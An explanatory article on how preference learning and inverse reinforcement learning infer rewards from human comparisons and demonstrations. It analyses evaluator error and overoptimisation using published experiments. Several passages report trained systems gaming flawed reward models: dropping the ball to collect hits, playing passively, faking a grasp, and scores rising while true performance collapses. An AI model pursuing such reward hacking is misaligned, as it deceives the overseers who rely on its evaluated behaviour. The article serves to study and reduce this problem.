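# What preference learning and inverse reinforcement learning require of human evaluators

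## How human feedback becomes a reward function, and what that assumes

Preference learning and inverse reinforcement learning are two methods of giving a computer system a goal that nobody has managed to write down. Both belong to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system tries out actions, receives a numerical score for them and shifts towards those that score well. Normally a programmer writes the scoring rule. This is easy in chess, where a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. It is much harder for a robot that should clear a table without breaking anything, or for a chatbot that should give good advice. A rule that only roughly captures the intention can reward behaviour nobody wanted. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) mentions game-playing systems that quit early because quitting avoided a penalty.

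A reward function can also be inferred from people. In preference-based reinforcement learning, people pick the better of two examples of behaviour. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), people perform the task, and an algorithm infers from their actions what they were trying to achieve. Developers of large language models use the first method, which they call reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

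Either way, the algorithm needs a human model, meaning an assumption about how people's answers or actions depend on what they want. The common human models are short formulas that are accurate only if people meet demanding conditions.

### From comparisons to a reward

A reward function scores behaviour by assigning a number r(s, a) to each action a taken in a situation s. A table-clearing robot might get a reward of 1 for each plate it puts in the sink and −5 for each plate it breaks. A sequence of situations and actions is called a trajectory, and a short piece of one is a segment or clip. If the robot delivers three plates and breaks one, the rewards along that trajectory add up to −2. Many formulas also multiply each reward by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step that passes before it, so that later rewards count for less.

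*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) established the usual method for learning a reward function from comparisons. An evaluator (anyone whose comparisons, rankings, ratings or demonstrations are used to infer the reward function) watches two clips of the system's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and marks one as better, both as equally good, or the pair as impossible to compare. A neural network, called the reward model, learns to predict these answers. Meanwhile, the system learns to do what the reward model currently scores highest, and the next clips come from its latest attempts.

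What connects the answers to the numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

A and B are the two segments. R(A) is the sum of the rewards r(s, a) over the steps of A, R(B) is the same sum for B, exp is the exponential function, and P is the probability that the evaluator picks A. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(R(A)) turns the right-hand side into 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B)))), so P depends only on the difference between the two totals. Christiano and colleagues compare this model to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger player wins.

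If one clip is worth 5 and another is worth 3, a difference of 2, the evaluator should pick the better one with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−2)), or about 0.88. The probability is 0.5 when the clips are worth the same and about 0.98 when they differ by 4. Many versions multiply the difference by a rationality parameter β, which represents how reliably the evaluator picks the better option. At β = 0, the evaluator chooses at random. At β = 0.5, the probability of picking a clip that is better by 2 is only about 0.73, and as β grows, it approaches 1.

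Training infers rewards from evaluators' choices by adjusting the reward model until those choices are as probable as possible under the formula. Suppose evaluators choose A over B 88 times in 100. The logarithm of the odds, ln(0.88 / 0.12), is about 2, so A's reward must be 2 higher than B's. If they choose B over C 73 times in 100, the same calculation gives a difference of about 1. A's reward is then 3 higher than C's, and the model predicts that A would beat C 95 times in 100, even if nobody has compared the two.

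Rewards of 3, 1 and 0 fit these answers. Rewards of 103, 101 and 100 fit equally well, because adding the same number to every reward leaves the differences unchanged. If β is unknown, halving the rewards to 1.5, 0.5 and 0 also fits, with an evaluator twice as reliable. The answers therefore determine the reward only up to scale and shift. This is harmless for trajectories of equal length, since neither change affects which behaviour scores best. Christiano and colleagues normalised their rewards to an average of zero and a constant spread.

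This procedure infers the size of reward differences from evaluators' mistakes. An evaluator who never made a mistake would choose A over B every time, whether A was slightly or enormously better, so the learner would find out only the order of the clips. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that, with unlimited data, noisy comparisons of the Bradley-Terry kind determine the reward more closely than noiseless ones, because the frequency of mistakes measures the distance between the options. The paper adds that this depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. The method therefore tolerates human error, but it measures reward differences correctly only if its assumptions about that error are right.

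### From demonstrations to a reward

In IRL the evaluator is a demonstrator, who gives feedback by doing the task. The learner observes which action the demonstrator took in each situation and looks for a reward function that would make those actions sensible. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) identifies three models of human behavior that most IRL algorithms are based on. All three use Q(s, a), the total discounted reward that the demonstrator can expect after taking action a in situation s.

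The oldest assumption is optimality. The demonstrator always takes an action with the highest Q(s, a), where Q is calculated assuming optimal actions from then on. Any action with an even slightly lower value has probability zero.

Boltzmann rationality is more forgiving:

P(a in situation s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, b))

The sum Σ runs over every action b available in s, and β is again the rationality parameter. Q still assumes perfect play after the current step. With two available actions, β = 1 and Q-values of 5 and 3, the demonstrator takes the better action with probability 0.88, as in the comparison of two clips.

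Under maximum causal entropy, the demonstrator's whole way of acting, written π, maximises the expected value of

Σ γᵗ ( r(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) + α H(π(sₜ₊₁)) )

Here t counts the steps, sₜ and aₜ are the situation and action at step t, and the reward may also depend on the next situation, sₜ₊₁. π(sₜ₊₁) is the set of probabilities with which the demonstrator chooses among actions in that next situation. H is the entropy of those probabilities, which is zero for someone who always does the same thing and grows as the choices become more evenly spread, and α is the weight on H. The result is again an exponential rule, with β equal to 1/α. A demonstrator who maximises causal entropy takes into account the randomness of their own later choices, whereas a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator values each action as though only the current choice were random.

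As with comparisons, what the learner can recover depends on the model of the demonstrator. An optimal demonstrator reveals which actions are best in the situations they visit. A Boltzmann-rational one also reveals how much better those actions are than the alternatives, because worse mistakes are rarer. Even so, Skalse and colleagues show that unlimited demonstrations do not fully determine how reward is divided between earlier and later steps, though this ambiguity never changes which behaviour is optimal in the setting where the learning took place.

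Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, model comparisons and demonstrations with a single formula. The person picks an option c from a set of options with probability proportional to exp(β r(c)). The set is the two clips on the screen for a comparison, and every trajectory the person could have produced for a demonstration, which the person has to search unaided. A demonstration carries more information than a comparison because the person chooses it over all the alternatives at once. It is also riskier to interpret because nobody observes the set. If the learner includes options the demonstrator never had, it will draw the wrong conclusion from the demonstrator not choosing them.

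Jeon and colleagues also offer the best available argument for the exponential form. If all we know about a person is that their choices come, on average, within some margin of the best reward, then the Boltzmann distribution has the most entropy of all the distributions that fit, so it adds the least further information. The argument is sound if the person is aiming at the reward in question and on average gets close, but that is in doubt when an evaluator is tired, out of their depth or looking at the wrong part of the screen.

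### What the formulas take for granted

The Bradley-Terry formula depends only on R(A), R(B) and possibly β, so it assumes that nothing else influences the evaluator's answer. Most of its other assumptions about evaluators follow from this.

The formula assumes that the evaluator pays attention to what is shown. Someone who clicks without looking picks A half the time, no matter how much better A is. But with β = 1 and a reward difference of 6, the formula predicts only about one wrong answer in 400, so Christiano and colleagues had to add an allowance for random answers.

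Another assumption is that the evaluator can tell better from worse. A positive β means that mistakes are most common when two options are nearly equal and become rarer as the gap between them widens. No positive β describes a novice who confidently mistakes a brilliant chess sacrifice for a blunder, because the gap there is large.

This approach assumes that the evaluator can see what matters. R adds up rewards over everything that happens in the clip, including things the video does not show. Christiano and colleagues used simulated robots whose standard reward functions penalise large torques, the turning forces at the joints. A person watching a clip cannot see torque, so the researchers removed that penalty from the tasks. They could do this because the simulation's designers knew exactly which part of the reward was invisible, but designers usually don't know this.

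The formula assumes that the evaluator judges consistently. Each clip has one total reward, so preferences must follow a single order, and the reward gap between A and C must equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each time by 73 to 27. Each split implies a reward gap of about 1, so A would have to be worth 3 more than itself. The best fit gives all three clips the same reward and predicts an even split for every pair, which fails to represent three clear preferences. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) traces such cycles to comparisons in which different attributes dominate. For example, accuracy might decide the first pair and tone the second. The formula also assumes that preferences stay the same over time, because R does not depend on when the evaluator judges.

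The formula assumes that the evaluator already holds a preference before being asked, and it treats the answer as a noisy reading of that preference. Psychologists have long doubted this. Kaufmann and colleagues cite research by Lichtenstein and Slovic, which found that people often construct their preferences while answering, so the way they are asked helps shape the answer. In *Lecture 8* of his RLHF course, Lambert adds that preferences drift during and after labelling. If so, collecting more answers to the same question gives a better estimate of what that way of asking produces, which may not be what the evaluator would want on reflection.

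Using a single reward function R assumes that all evaluators share one standard. R does not depend on who is answering, and developers usually pool everyone's answers. If 60 of 100 evaluators would always choose A and the other 40 would always choose B, the fitted difference in reward between A and B is ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.4. This represents a weak preference for A that none of the evaluators holds.

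The usual set-up assumes that evaluators answer sincerely, so it treats the preferences they report as the ones they have. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) separates the two. Evaluators can benefit from misreporting their preferences when the system will later divide something among the people who train it.

Textbooks acknowledge some of these assumptions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), for instance, lists the assumptions that preferences are transitive, that reward is a single scalar, that preferences depend only on reward differences, and that there are no annotator effects. It notes that these often fail in practice. It does not list attention, visibility or sincerity, which are easy to overlook because no symbol in the formula represents them.

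Demonstrators must meet all seven conditions, in a somewhat different form. They must attend to the task, perceive the relevant features of the situation, and pursue in earnest one stable goal that they had before they started. If the learner pools several demonstrators, they must share that goal. Telling better from worse becomes much harder, because the demonstrator must judge every available action by its consequences many steps ahead. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that even the Boltzmann model, which researchers adopted to allow for imperfect people, assumes that the person estimates the long-term value of each action perfectly and errs only in choosing among them.

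Unlike other evaluators, demonstrators must be able to perform the task, not just recognize a good result. Christiano and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips using 900 comparisons made in less than an hour. A person would find it very hard to demonstrate a backflip by steering the robot's joints. Inability also misleads the learner in a way that is hard to detect, because the record looks the same whether a demonstrator drops a plate through clumsiness or because they don't care about plates.

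### Random error, systematic error and safe use

Researchers can use the formulas without believing that these assumptions are literally true. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defends the Bradley-Terry model as a local approximation to a complicated process, valid for examples like those evaluators have judged. Whether an approximation is good enough depends first on the kind of mistakes evaluators make.

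Random errors are mistakes unrelated to the content being judged. If evaluators toss a coin on one question in five and otherwise follow the formula, a clip that is better by 2 wins about 80 times in 100 instead of 88, and the fitted difference shrinks from 2 to 1.4. The fitted differences are too small, but the better clip still scores higher, and more labels make it less likely that chance reverses the order.

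Systematic errors are mistakes that depend on a clip's content. Suppose evaluators unknowingly add 3 points to any clip in which the robot moves smoothly. They respond to a smooth clip worth 3 as if it were worth 6, so a better clip worth 5 wins only 27 times in 100. A million more labels would estimate that figure more precisely, but the reward model would still learn to prefer smooth movement to clean tables.

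Fatigue can cause either random or systematic error. A tired evaluator who always clicks the left-hand clip adds random error, provided that the software shuffles the sides, but one who picks whichever answer looks more thorough adds systematic error. Even pure guessing becomes systematic if people guess more on harder subjects, because the reward model then learns that quality matters less on those subjects.

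More data also fails to help when the answers do not fit the formula. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that the fitted model then converges on the nearest Bradley-Terry approximation. In a simulation with 131,072 comparisons, the model's predicted choice probabilities were off by 0.028 on average when the formula had generated the answers, and by 0.066 when it had not. The approximation is nearest only on the pairs that evaluators compared, so the error may be larger on the other pairs that training reaches.

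Training searches for whatever behaviour the reward model scores highest, and a high score can come from real quality or from an overestimate. The harder the search, the more overestimates it finds. As a rough illustration, if all behaviours are equally good and the reward model's errors are independent and normally distributed, the same reward model will overrate the top scorer among 10 behaviours by about 1.5 standard deviations on average, and the top scorer among 1,000 by about 3.2. Systematic error makes the effect worse, because the training system can learn what the reward model consistently overrates and produce it everywhere, instead of finding overestimates one at a time.

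Researchers call the result overoptimisation, which *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines as the stretch of training in which the learned reward keeps rising while the true reward falls. Gao and colleagues measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They replaced the human evaluators with a fixed "gold" reward model, trained further reward models on its labels, and optimised language models against those. As the language models moved away from their starting point, the gold score rose and then fell. Because the gold model defined true quality in this experiment, evaluator error could not have caused the decline. Imperfect learning from the gold model's labels was enough to cause it, and human error adds to the problem.

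Christiano and colleagues saw something similar in the video game Pong. When they collected all comparisons at the start of training, some systems learned to avoid losing points but never to score any, and kept the ball going back and forth endlessly. These labels also came from the game's score. The early clips had not covered the kind of play the system later reached. The remedy was to keep asking for comparisons as its behaviour changed.

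A reward model's accuracy on a test set of comparisons is a poor measure of whether it is fit for use. A better criterion is that feedback is used safely when optimising the learned reward does not produce behaviour that a fully informed evaluator would reject. The criterion specifies a fully informed evaluator because one who cannot see broken plates behind the sink will approve of a robot that hides them there. A reward model can get scale, shift and many individual comparisons wrong and still meet this criterion, as long as the behaviour it scores highest is acceptable.

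The same labels can be safe in this sense for one use and unsafe for another. A reward model that is good enough for choosing the best of four drafts may fail under weeks of reinforcement learning. Moving to a new environment can be just as damaging. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for many kinds of feedback, if actions have different consequences in the new environment, the data may place no constraint on the rewards of those actions. With several evaluators, one also has to specify whose rejection counts.

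## Attention of contractors comparing short video clips

Christiano and colleagues tested preference learning on about the easiest evaluation work possible. Contractors compared one- or two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game, taking three to five seconds per answer on average. The clips showed most of what mattered, and the researchers had told the contractors what counted as good. The obvious risk was inattention, since an experiment could require thousands of answers and up to five hours of human time. Every robot task and game had a scoring rule hidden from the learner, so the researchers could measure how much the contractors' mistakes reduced the learner's performance.

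### What the contractors did

Contractors had instructions to pick the clip in which "better things happen" and to judge only what they saw. A short guide gave the criteria for each task. For the Hopper, a one-legged robot, the first criterion was moving to the right, and the height of its centre broke ties. Contractors judging an Atari game first played it for five minutes.

Contractors needed a while to make sense of very short clips, but the time they spent on longer clips grew in proportion to clip length. The researchers chose the shortest length for which this was true.

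Contractors could also click "tie" or "can't tell". A tie counts as half a vote for each clip. It adds −½ ln P − ½ ln(1 − P) to the quantity that training minimises, where P is the predicted probability of choosing the first clip. That expression is smallest at P = ½, so training on a tie moves the two clips' predicted rewards closer together. The software discarded any pair marked "can't tell". In the pendulum task, contractors were to use "tie" when the pendulum had fallen in both clips and "can't tell" when the pendulum was off the side of the screen. Without these buttons, a contractor with no opinion would have to guess, and the guess would count as much as a considered answer.

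Contractors gave 700 answers per task for most of the eight robot tasks. The researchers also ran the same training with a simulated evaluator that always picked the clip with the higher true reward. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as these error-free labels to equally efficient, depending on the task. On the Atari games, 5,500 human labels often did about as well as 3,300 error-free ones. Christiano and colleagues suggest that labelling errors, differences between contractors, and an uneven pace of work that concentrated labels on a few stretches of play could explain the gap. The figures are rough, because each human result comes from a single training run and one of the researchers did the labelling for two of the robots.

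A developer could cheaply make up for a loss of efficiency of this size by buying twice as many labels, but only if the mistakes are random. By the paper's estimate, 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage.

### An allowance for random answers

The Bradley-Terry formula predicts almost no mistakes on easy pairs, but contractors answered with the arrow keys, and a finger slips as often on an easy pair as on a hard one. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of answers are random. In the other 90% of cases, the contractor picks clip A with the formula's probability P. In the random 10%, the contractor picks A half the time. Together this gives

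0.9 × P + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.9P + 0.05

The predicted probability can now never fall below 0.05 or rise above 0.95.

The allowance for mistakes limits how much one wrong answer can add to the log-loss, the quantity that training minimises. The log-loss for each answer is −ln of the probability that the model gave to that answer. Suppose clip A's reward is 10 higher than clip B's and a contractor picks B by mistake. The plain formula gives this answer a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(10)), or about 0.000045, so the log-loss is 10. With the allowance, the probability is about 0.05 and the log-loss is about 3. At a reward difference of 20, the log-loss is 20 under the plain formula and still about 3 with the allowance.

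Training can reduce a large loss by shrinking the gap between the predicted rewards for clips A and B. Under the plain formula, a fitted gap of 10 requires about 22,000 right answers for each wrong one. With an allowance for mistaken answers, 19 are enough. Without that allowance, a contractor who slips on 5% of answers compresses the reward scale unevenly. A true difference of 10 comes out as about 2.9, but a true difference of 1 shrinks only to 0.89. If a crash is ten times as bad as missing a point, the reward model would treat it as only about three times as bad, and a system trained on that model would accept a crash in exchange for four points.

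The allowance is one case of a general result about flipped answers. Let ε be the probability that a contractor gives the opposite of the answer they would otherwise have given. The probability q that they pick A is then

q = (1 − ε)P + ε(1 − P) = ε + (1 − 2ε)P

Subtracting one half from both sides gives

q − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(P − ½)

With ε = 0.05, q is again 0.9P + 0.05, so answering at random 10% of the time has the same effect as flipping 5% of answers. As long as ε is below one half, 1 − 2ε is positive and q is above one half exactly when P is, so most answers still favour the better clip. Because q rises with P, contractors' answers also preserve the order of A and B when each is compared only with the same third clip. But flipped answers increase the number of labels needed to detect a preference by a factor of roughly 1 / (1 − 2ε)², which is about 1.2 when contractors flip 5% of answers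 and 25 when they flip 40%.

This holds only if ε is the same for every pair. Suppose A is worth 3 more than C, and B is worth 2 more than C. Contractors comparing B with C follow the formula exactly, but something in the A–C pairs confuses them and they flip a quarter of those answers. A then beats C only 73 times in 100, which implies a difference of about 1. The reward model therefore ranks B above A, even though the flipping rate stayed well below one half.

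### Contractors who taught a different goal

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, used the same 10% allowance for error in nine games, with up to 6,800 labels per run. Their human annotators gave wrong answers 5 to 10% of the time. To isolate the effect of these mistakes, they repeated the training with simulated annotators that mislabelled pairs at fixed rates. Error rates of 5 to 10% did only minor damage in most games.

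A few wrong labels did severe harm in Montezuma's Revenge, an exploration game in which points are rare. Most pairs of clips from such a game contain no points, so few labels carry any information about what earns them. This is probably why the wrong labels did so much harm.

Training on human labels gave clearly worse results than training on error-free ones in Montezuma's Revenge, Pong and Breakout, and random mistakes explain only part of the difference. In Montezuma's Revenge, the annotator marked down clips in which the character died, although the game's score does not penalise death, and the system learned to play passively. The annotator also favoured clips in which the character seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. This trapped the system in repetitive, fruitless movements, which Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits".

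In Pong and Breakout, evaluators cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so it was sometimes worth it for the agent to drop the ball and get an easy hit when play restarted. The mistake is understandable, because a hit is often the only sign of good play in a clip of under two seconds, and the earlier Breakout instructions from Christiano and colleagues had listed hitting the ball first. But more labels would not have corrected these errors, because they were systematic.

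Evaluators can help a system learn even when their judgments depart from the official score. In the racing game Enduro, Christiano and colleagues found that people rewarded any progress towards passing other cars. A system trained on their answers did better than one trained on the game's real score, because the second system rarely passed a car by trial and error. Rewarding progress works when progress leads to the goal, but in Breakout the system could collect hits without getting closer to a high score.

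Ibarz and colleagues also gave the learner demonstrations by an expert game tester. These helped greatly in games that require exploration, but the tester was weaker at some games than others. In Enduro, the demonstrations averaged 641 points, while systems trained on preferences alone reached about 1,600. Imitating the tester limited the system's score, and extra feedback raised it only when the system had no demonstrations to imitate.

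In some runs, the researchers also generated labels automatically by pairing clips of the system's early play with demonstration clips and recording the demonstration as better. This hurt performance in Breakout, where the demonstrator averaged only 38 points and never used the best strategy, tunneling through the wall and bouncing the ball behind it. Asking people to rank demonstrations by quality avoids assuming that every demonstration is good.

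### Feedback that continues during training

To test what happens when the feedback stops, Ibarz and colleagues froze the reward model from the best run of each game and trained a new system on it from scratch. Performance did not improve significantly in any game, although a finished reward model should make learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new system did much worse. Its predicted reward rose steadily while its real score collapsed, because it had found behaviour that the reward model overrated.

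When feedback continued, annotators could rate such behaviour lower as soon as it became common. The researchers found no lasting exploitation in those runs, although performance sometimes dropped temporarily, especially when the labels were noisy. This result and the endless Pong rallies that Christiano and colleagues saw are good evidence for asking for comparisons throughout training.

Ongoing feedback can correct the reward model only where evaluators recognise that something is wrong. In the human runs of Pong and Breakout, annotators labelled new clips about every six hours, but the learned reward still favoured hits over points because the annotators' answers also favoured hits. Likewise, people who are fooled by a robot hand that only seems to grasp an object will keep approving it.

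### Simulated and real evaluators

Human labels are slow to collect, so most research on preference learning uses simulated evaluators. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a set of them. Each knows the task's true reward but departs from perfect labelling in one way:

- The mistaken teacher flips 10% of its answers.
- The stochastic teacher follows the Bradley-Terry formula with β = 1, so it often errs on close pairs.
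- The short-sighted teacher gives each step 0.9 times the weight of the step after it. In a clip of 50 steps, the last ten carry about two-thirds of the weight.
- The skipping teacher discards a pair when neither clip contains much reward.
- The equal teacher declares a tie when the two totals are close.

The researchers tested these teachers on two walking robots and two robot-arm tasks. Wrong labels from the mistaken and stochastic teachers often led to poor performance, while skipped pairs and ties did little harm. On the four-legged robot, the harder of the two walking tasks, skips and ties even produced better results than perfect labels. This is likely because the perfect teacher must name a winner even when two clips are almost identical, so the reward model learns a trivial difference as if it were a clear one. These results are a good reason to keep the "tie" and "can't tell" buttons.

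Mistakes at a 10% rate were mostly harmless in the Atari experiments but led to poor results in B-Pref. This may be because B-Pref used different tasks and learning algorithms, and its standard learner made no allowance for random answers. Lee and colleagues also tested a correction that they describe as following the earlier papers, and it helped little. However, they applied the formula to the label instead of the prediction, replacing a label of 1 with 0.95 and 0 with 0.05. With this version, a wrong label at a reward difference of 10 still produces a log-loss of 9.5. Their result is therefore weak evidence about the original allowance, which cuts that loss to 3.

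*Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) compared simulated labels with labels from 2,033 people in 46 countries. The participants judged pairs of clips of a simulated two-legged robot learning to stand, walk or run. Fifty people judged each pair, and the majority answer became the label. The simulated evaluator always chose the clip with the higher true reward. The table gives each system's score as a share of the score from training on the true reward.

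| Stage of training | Labels | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After one round of feedback on identical pairs | Crowd | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| | Simulated | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Full training, up to step 190,000 | Crowd | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| | Simulated | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Full training, steps 190,000 to 500,000 | Crowd | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| | Simulated | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

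The crowd's labels were better than the simulated evaluator's at the start, when the robot was mostly flailing. Metcalf and colleagues attribute this to the crowd marking some pairs as ties, which the simulated evaluator never did. The crowd fell behind after the last round of feedback, which came at step 190,000. The researchers conclude that people guide a system less well once its behaviour is close to the target. The timing also fits the Atari results on frozen reward models, since training continued for another 310,000 steps with no further feedback to correct the reward model.

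Inattention cannot explain much of this gap. If each participant were wrong 30% of the time at random, a majority of 50 would be wrong on only about one pair in a thousand. Yet in the first round the crowd's label matched the simulated one on only 71% of pairs for standing, 75% for walking and 58% for running. Ties account for part of the mismatch. The rest suggests that people shared an idea of good movement that differed from the scoring rule. An example of walking learned from the crowd's labels was actually a run, with both feet off the ground.

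Keeping only the pairs on which people agreed most did not help. After one round of feedback, the 100 pairs with the highest agreement produced a score of 0.56 for walking, compared with 0.87 for 100 pairs chosen at random. For standing, the scores were 0.55 and 0.66, and for running there was no clear difference. The pairs with the most agreement may be the obvious ones, from which the reward model learns little about finer distinctions.

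### Errors that depend on the clip

Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether it matters which comparisons are mislabeled. They call systematic error "feature-dependent noise". They trained simulated robots with 10, 20, 30 or 40% of the labels flipped. The higher rates are extreme for short video clips, though less so for comparisons of language-model answers. In some runs they spread the flips evenly over all pairs. In others they concentrated them on certain pairs, such as clips that looked alike, differed in the force applied at the robot's joints, or currently received nearly the same score from the reward model.

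The learner used RIME, a method designed to remove random errors. RIME compares each label with the reward model's prediction, keeps labels that roughly match it, and reverses some that differ strongly.

Of these three kinds of flips, those concentrated where the reward model was unsure did the most consistent damage. With 30% of labels flipped, a running robot called HalfCheetah scored 473 when the flips were evenly spread and 182 when they fell on the uncertain pairs. At 40%, the scores were 309 and 2. The flipping formula helps explain this. Within the uncertain group, the simulated evaluator was always wrong, so ε was 1 and the order reversed. RIME could not detect these errors because the labels did not contradict any strong prediction by the reward model.

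Other feature-dependent errors did less harm than random ones. With 30% of labels flipped, a two-legged robot scored 363 when the flips were random, 517 when they fell on similar clips and 625 when they depended on joint forces. Similar clips usually have similar rewards, so ranking them in the wrong order misleads the reward model only slightly. Li and colleagues suggest that errors tied to joint forces are easy for RIME to detect because they all have the same visible cause.

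The tests covered three robots and eight kinds of concentrated error, one of them built specifically to evade RIME. Concentrated errors led to lower average scores than evenly spread errors in 20 of 24 comparisons when 10% of labels were flipped, but in only 11 of 24 when 20% were flipped. Each average comes from five runs with widely varying results, so the individual comparisons are weak evidence. Together, though, they indicate that the proportion of wrong labels is a poor guide to how much damage those labels do.

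The same researchers also used AI models that can interpret images as evaluators. In a simple task, balancing a pole on a cart, the smallest model gave the wrong answer on 46% of pairs. The system still learned the task fairly well, scoring −201, because most of the errors were on nearly identical images. When the same proportion of errors was random, the system failed completely, scoring −2,237. In a harder task, moving a football into a goal with a robot arm, the models sometimes failed to detect the ball. They were wrong on 30 to 46% of pairs, and no system learned the task.

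Li and colleagues found that giving less weight to pairs the evaluator was likely to judge wrongly worked better than RIME, at least for the two-legged robot when the errors were on similar clips. But this method requires knowing in advance which features mislead the evaluator. All the evaluators were programs, and Li and colleagues leave it to future user studies to measure how often people make each kind of mistake.

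Two evaluators with the same error rate can have opposite effects on what a robot learns. Suppose both judge the same 1,000 pairs of clips of a robot learning to walk. In 50 of the pairs, one clip shows the robot diving onto its face and the other shows it taking proper steps, which is better. Both evaluators answer 950 comparisons correctly. The first makes 50 mistakes at random, so only two or three of them involve dives. The second gets all 50 dive comparisons wrong and no others, because a dive looks like rapid progress in a one-second clip.

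The first evaluator's answers still favour steps by a wide margin, and the 10% error allowance is enough to handle those mistakes but not the second evaluator's. If the reward model correctly gives steps a reward 4 higher than dives, the second evaluator's 50 answers add about 136 to the log-loss. If it ranks dives far above steps, they add less than 3, so training will produce that ranking.

Continuing to collect feedback would make the problem worse, because a system rewarded for diving will dive more often. Once half of all clips show dives, half of all randomly chosen pairs will compare a dive with proper steps, and the second evaluator will misjudge every one of them. The first evaluator will still be wrong 5% of the time.

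## Consistency in ranking imperfect demonstrations

A poor Breakout player can usually tell which of two games went better. Ordinary IRL doesn't use this ability. It looks for a reward function under which the demonstrations are nearly optimal, so a system trained on that reward plays about as well as the demonstrator. If someone also ranks the demonstrations, IRL can look for a reward that increases from the worst to the best, and a system can then be trained to earn more reward than any of the demonstrations. The evaluator no longer needs expert skill but must rank consistently and by the right standard.

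### Fitting a reward to a ranking

Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, turned this idea into a method called T-REX, short for Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation. Their Atari experiments had four steps:

1. They collected 12 complete games from players of varying and mostly poor quality. T-REX needs only the screen images, with the score hidden, and no record of the player's button presses.
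2. They ranked the 12 games from worst to best, which gives 66 pairs.
3. They trained a neural network to assign a reward to each moment on screen, so that the rewards add up to more over the better game of each pair. The training uses the Bradley-Terry formula.
4. They trained a new system by reinforcement learning to collect as much of this reward as possible. Nobody gave any feedback during this step.

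To get more training examples from 66 pairs of games, the researchers usually cut the games into 6,000 pairs of short excerpts and gave each excerpt the rank of its game. Some of these labels are wrong, because a good game has dull stretches. The researchers made sure that the excerpt from the better game never started earlier than the one from the worse game. This improved the results, but it also encourages a reward that rises simply because a game has gone on longer.

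A ranking contains information that even perfect demonstrations lack. Suppose a demonstrator always takes the best of three routes. The demonstrations don't show whether the other two are slightly slower or lead off a cliff. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, use a similar example to prove that a reward function can make the expert's choice optimal and still assign the same value to a bad alternative and a terrible one. A ranking of all three routes rules out that reward function. They also show that each randomly chosen ranked pair eliminates about half of the remaining wrong reward functions, so seven pairs would eliminate 99%. The 99% figure is idealised because it assumes error-free rankings and independent pairs, but it helps explain how 12 games can be enough.

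### Scores compared with the demonstrators' own

In the main Atari test, Brown and colleagues saved game-playing systems at intervals during training and ranked the games those systems played by real score. In a second test, crowd workers ranked the same games. Each T-REX score below is the best of three training runs, so a typical run would do worse.

| Game | Best demonstration | Average demonstration | T-REX with true ranking | Accuracy of crowd's ranking | T-REX with crowd's ranking |
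|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 686 | 3,336 | 63% | 3,457 |
| Breakout | 32 | 15 | 221 | 88% | 253 |
| Enduro | 84 | 40 | 587 | 59% | 0 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 6,742 | 0 | 78% | 3 |
| Pong | −6 | −16 | −2 | 80% | −13 |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 627 | 32,346 | 76% | 66,082 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 373 | 747 | 80% | 655 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 333 | 1,033 | 85% | 1,005 |

With the true ranking of the demonstrations, T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games. A leading method that copies the demonstrations scored below the average demonstration in every game.

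Not all of these gains come from learning the goal. In Q\*bert, the system learned to lure an enemy off the edge repeatedly, which no demonstration had shown. The learned reward tracked the real score poorly in that game, so luck probably contributed a good deal to the huge result. In Pong, the learned reward favoured long, close games. The system scored zero in Hero, a maze game with several objectives.

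Ibarz and colleagues combined demonstrations with 3,400 comparisons and beat their best demonstration in only three of nine games. Their demonstrations were on average 38 times better than those for T-REX, so they were much harder to beat. Even with weaker demonstrations and at most 66 comparisons, T-REX scored higher in three of the seven games that both groups tried.

T-REX also learned from recordings of human novices, ranked by score, and beat the best novice in three of five games. It scored 1,092 to the best novice's 470 in Space Invaders, and 20,000 to 4,210 in Video Pinball. But it scored below the best novice in Ms Pacman, and in Montezuma's Revenge it scored 0 to the best novice's 2,600. Both games, like Hero, require navigating a maze while balancing several aims.

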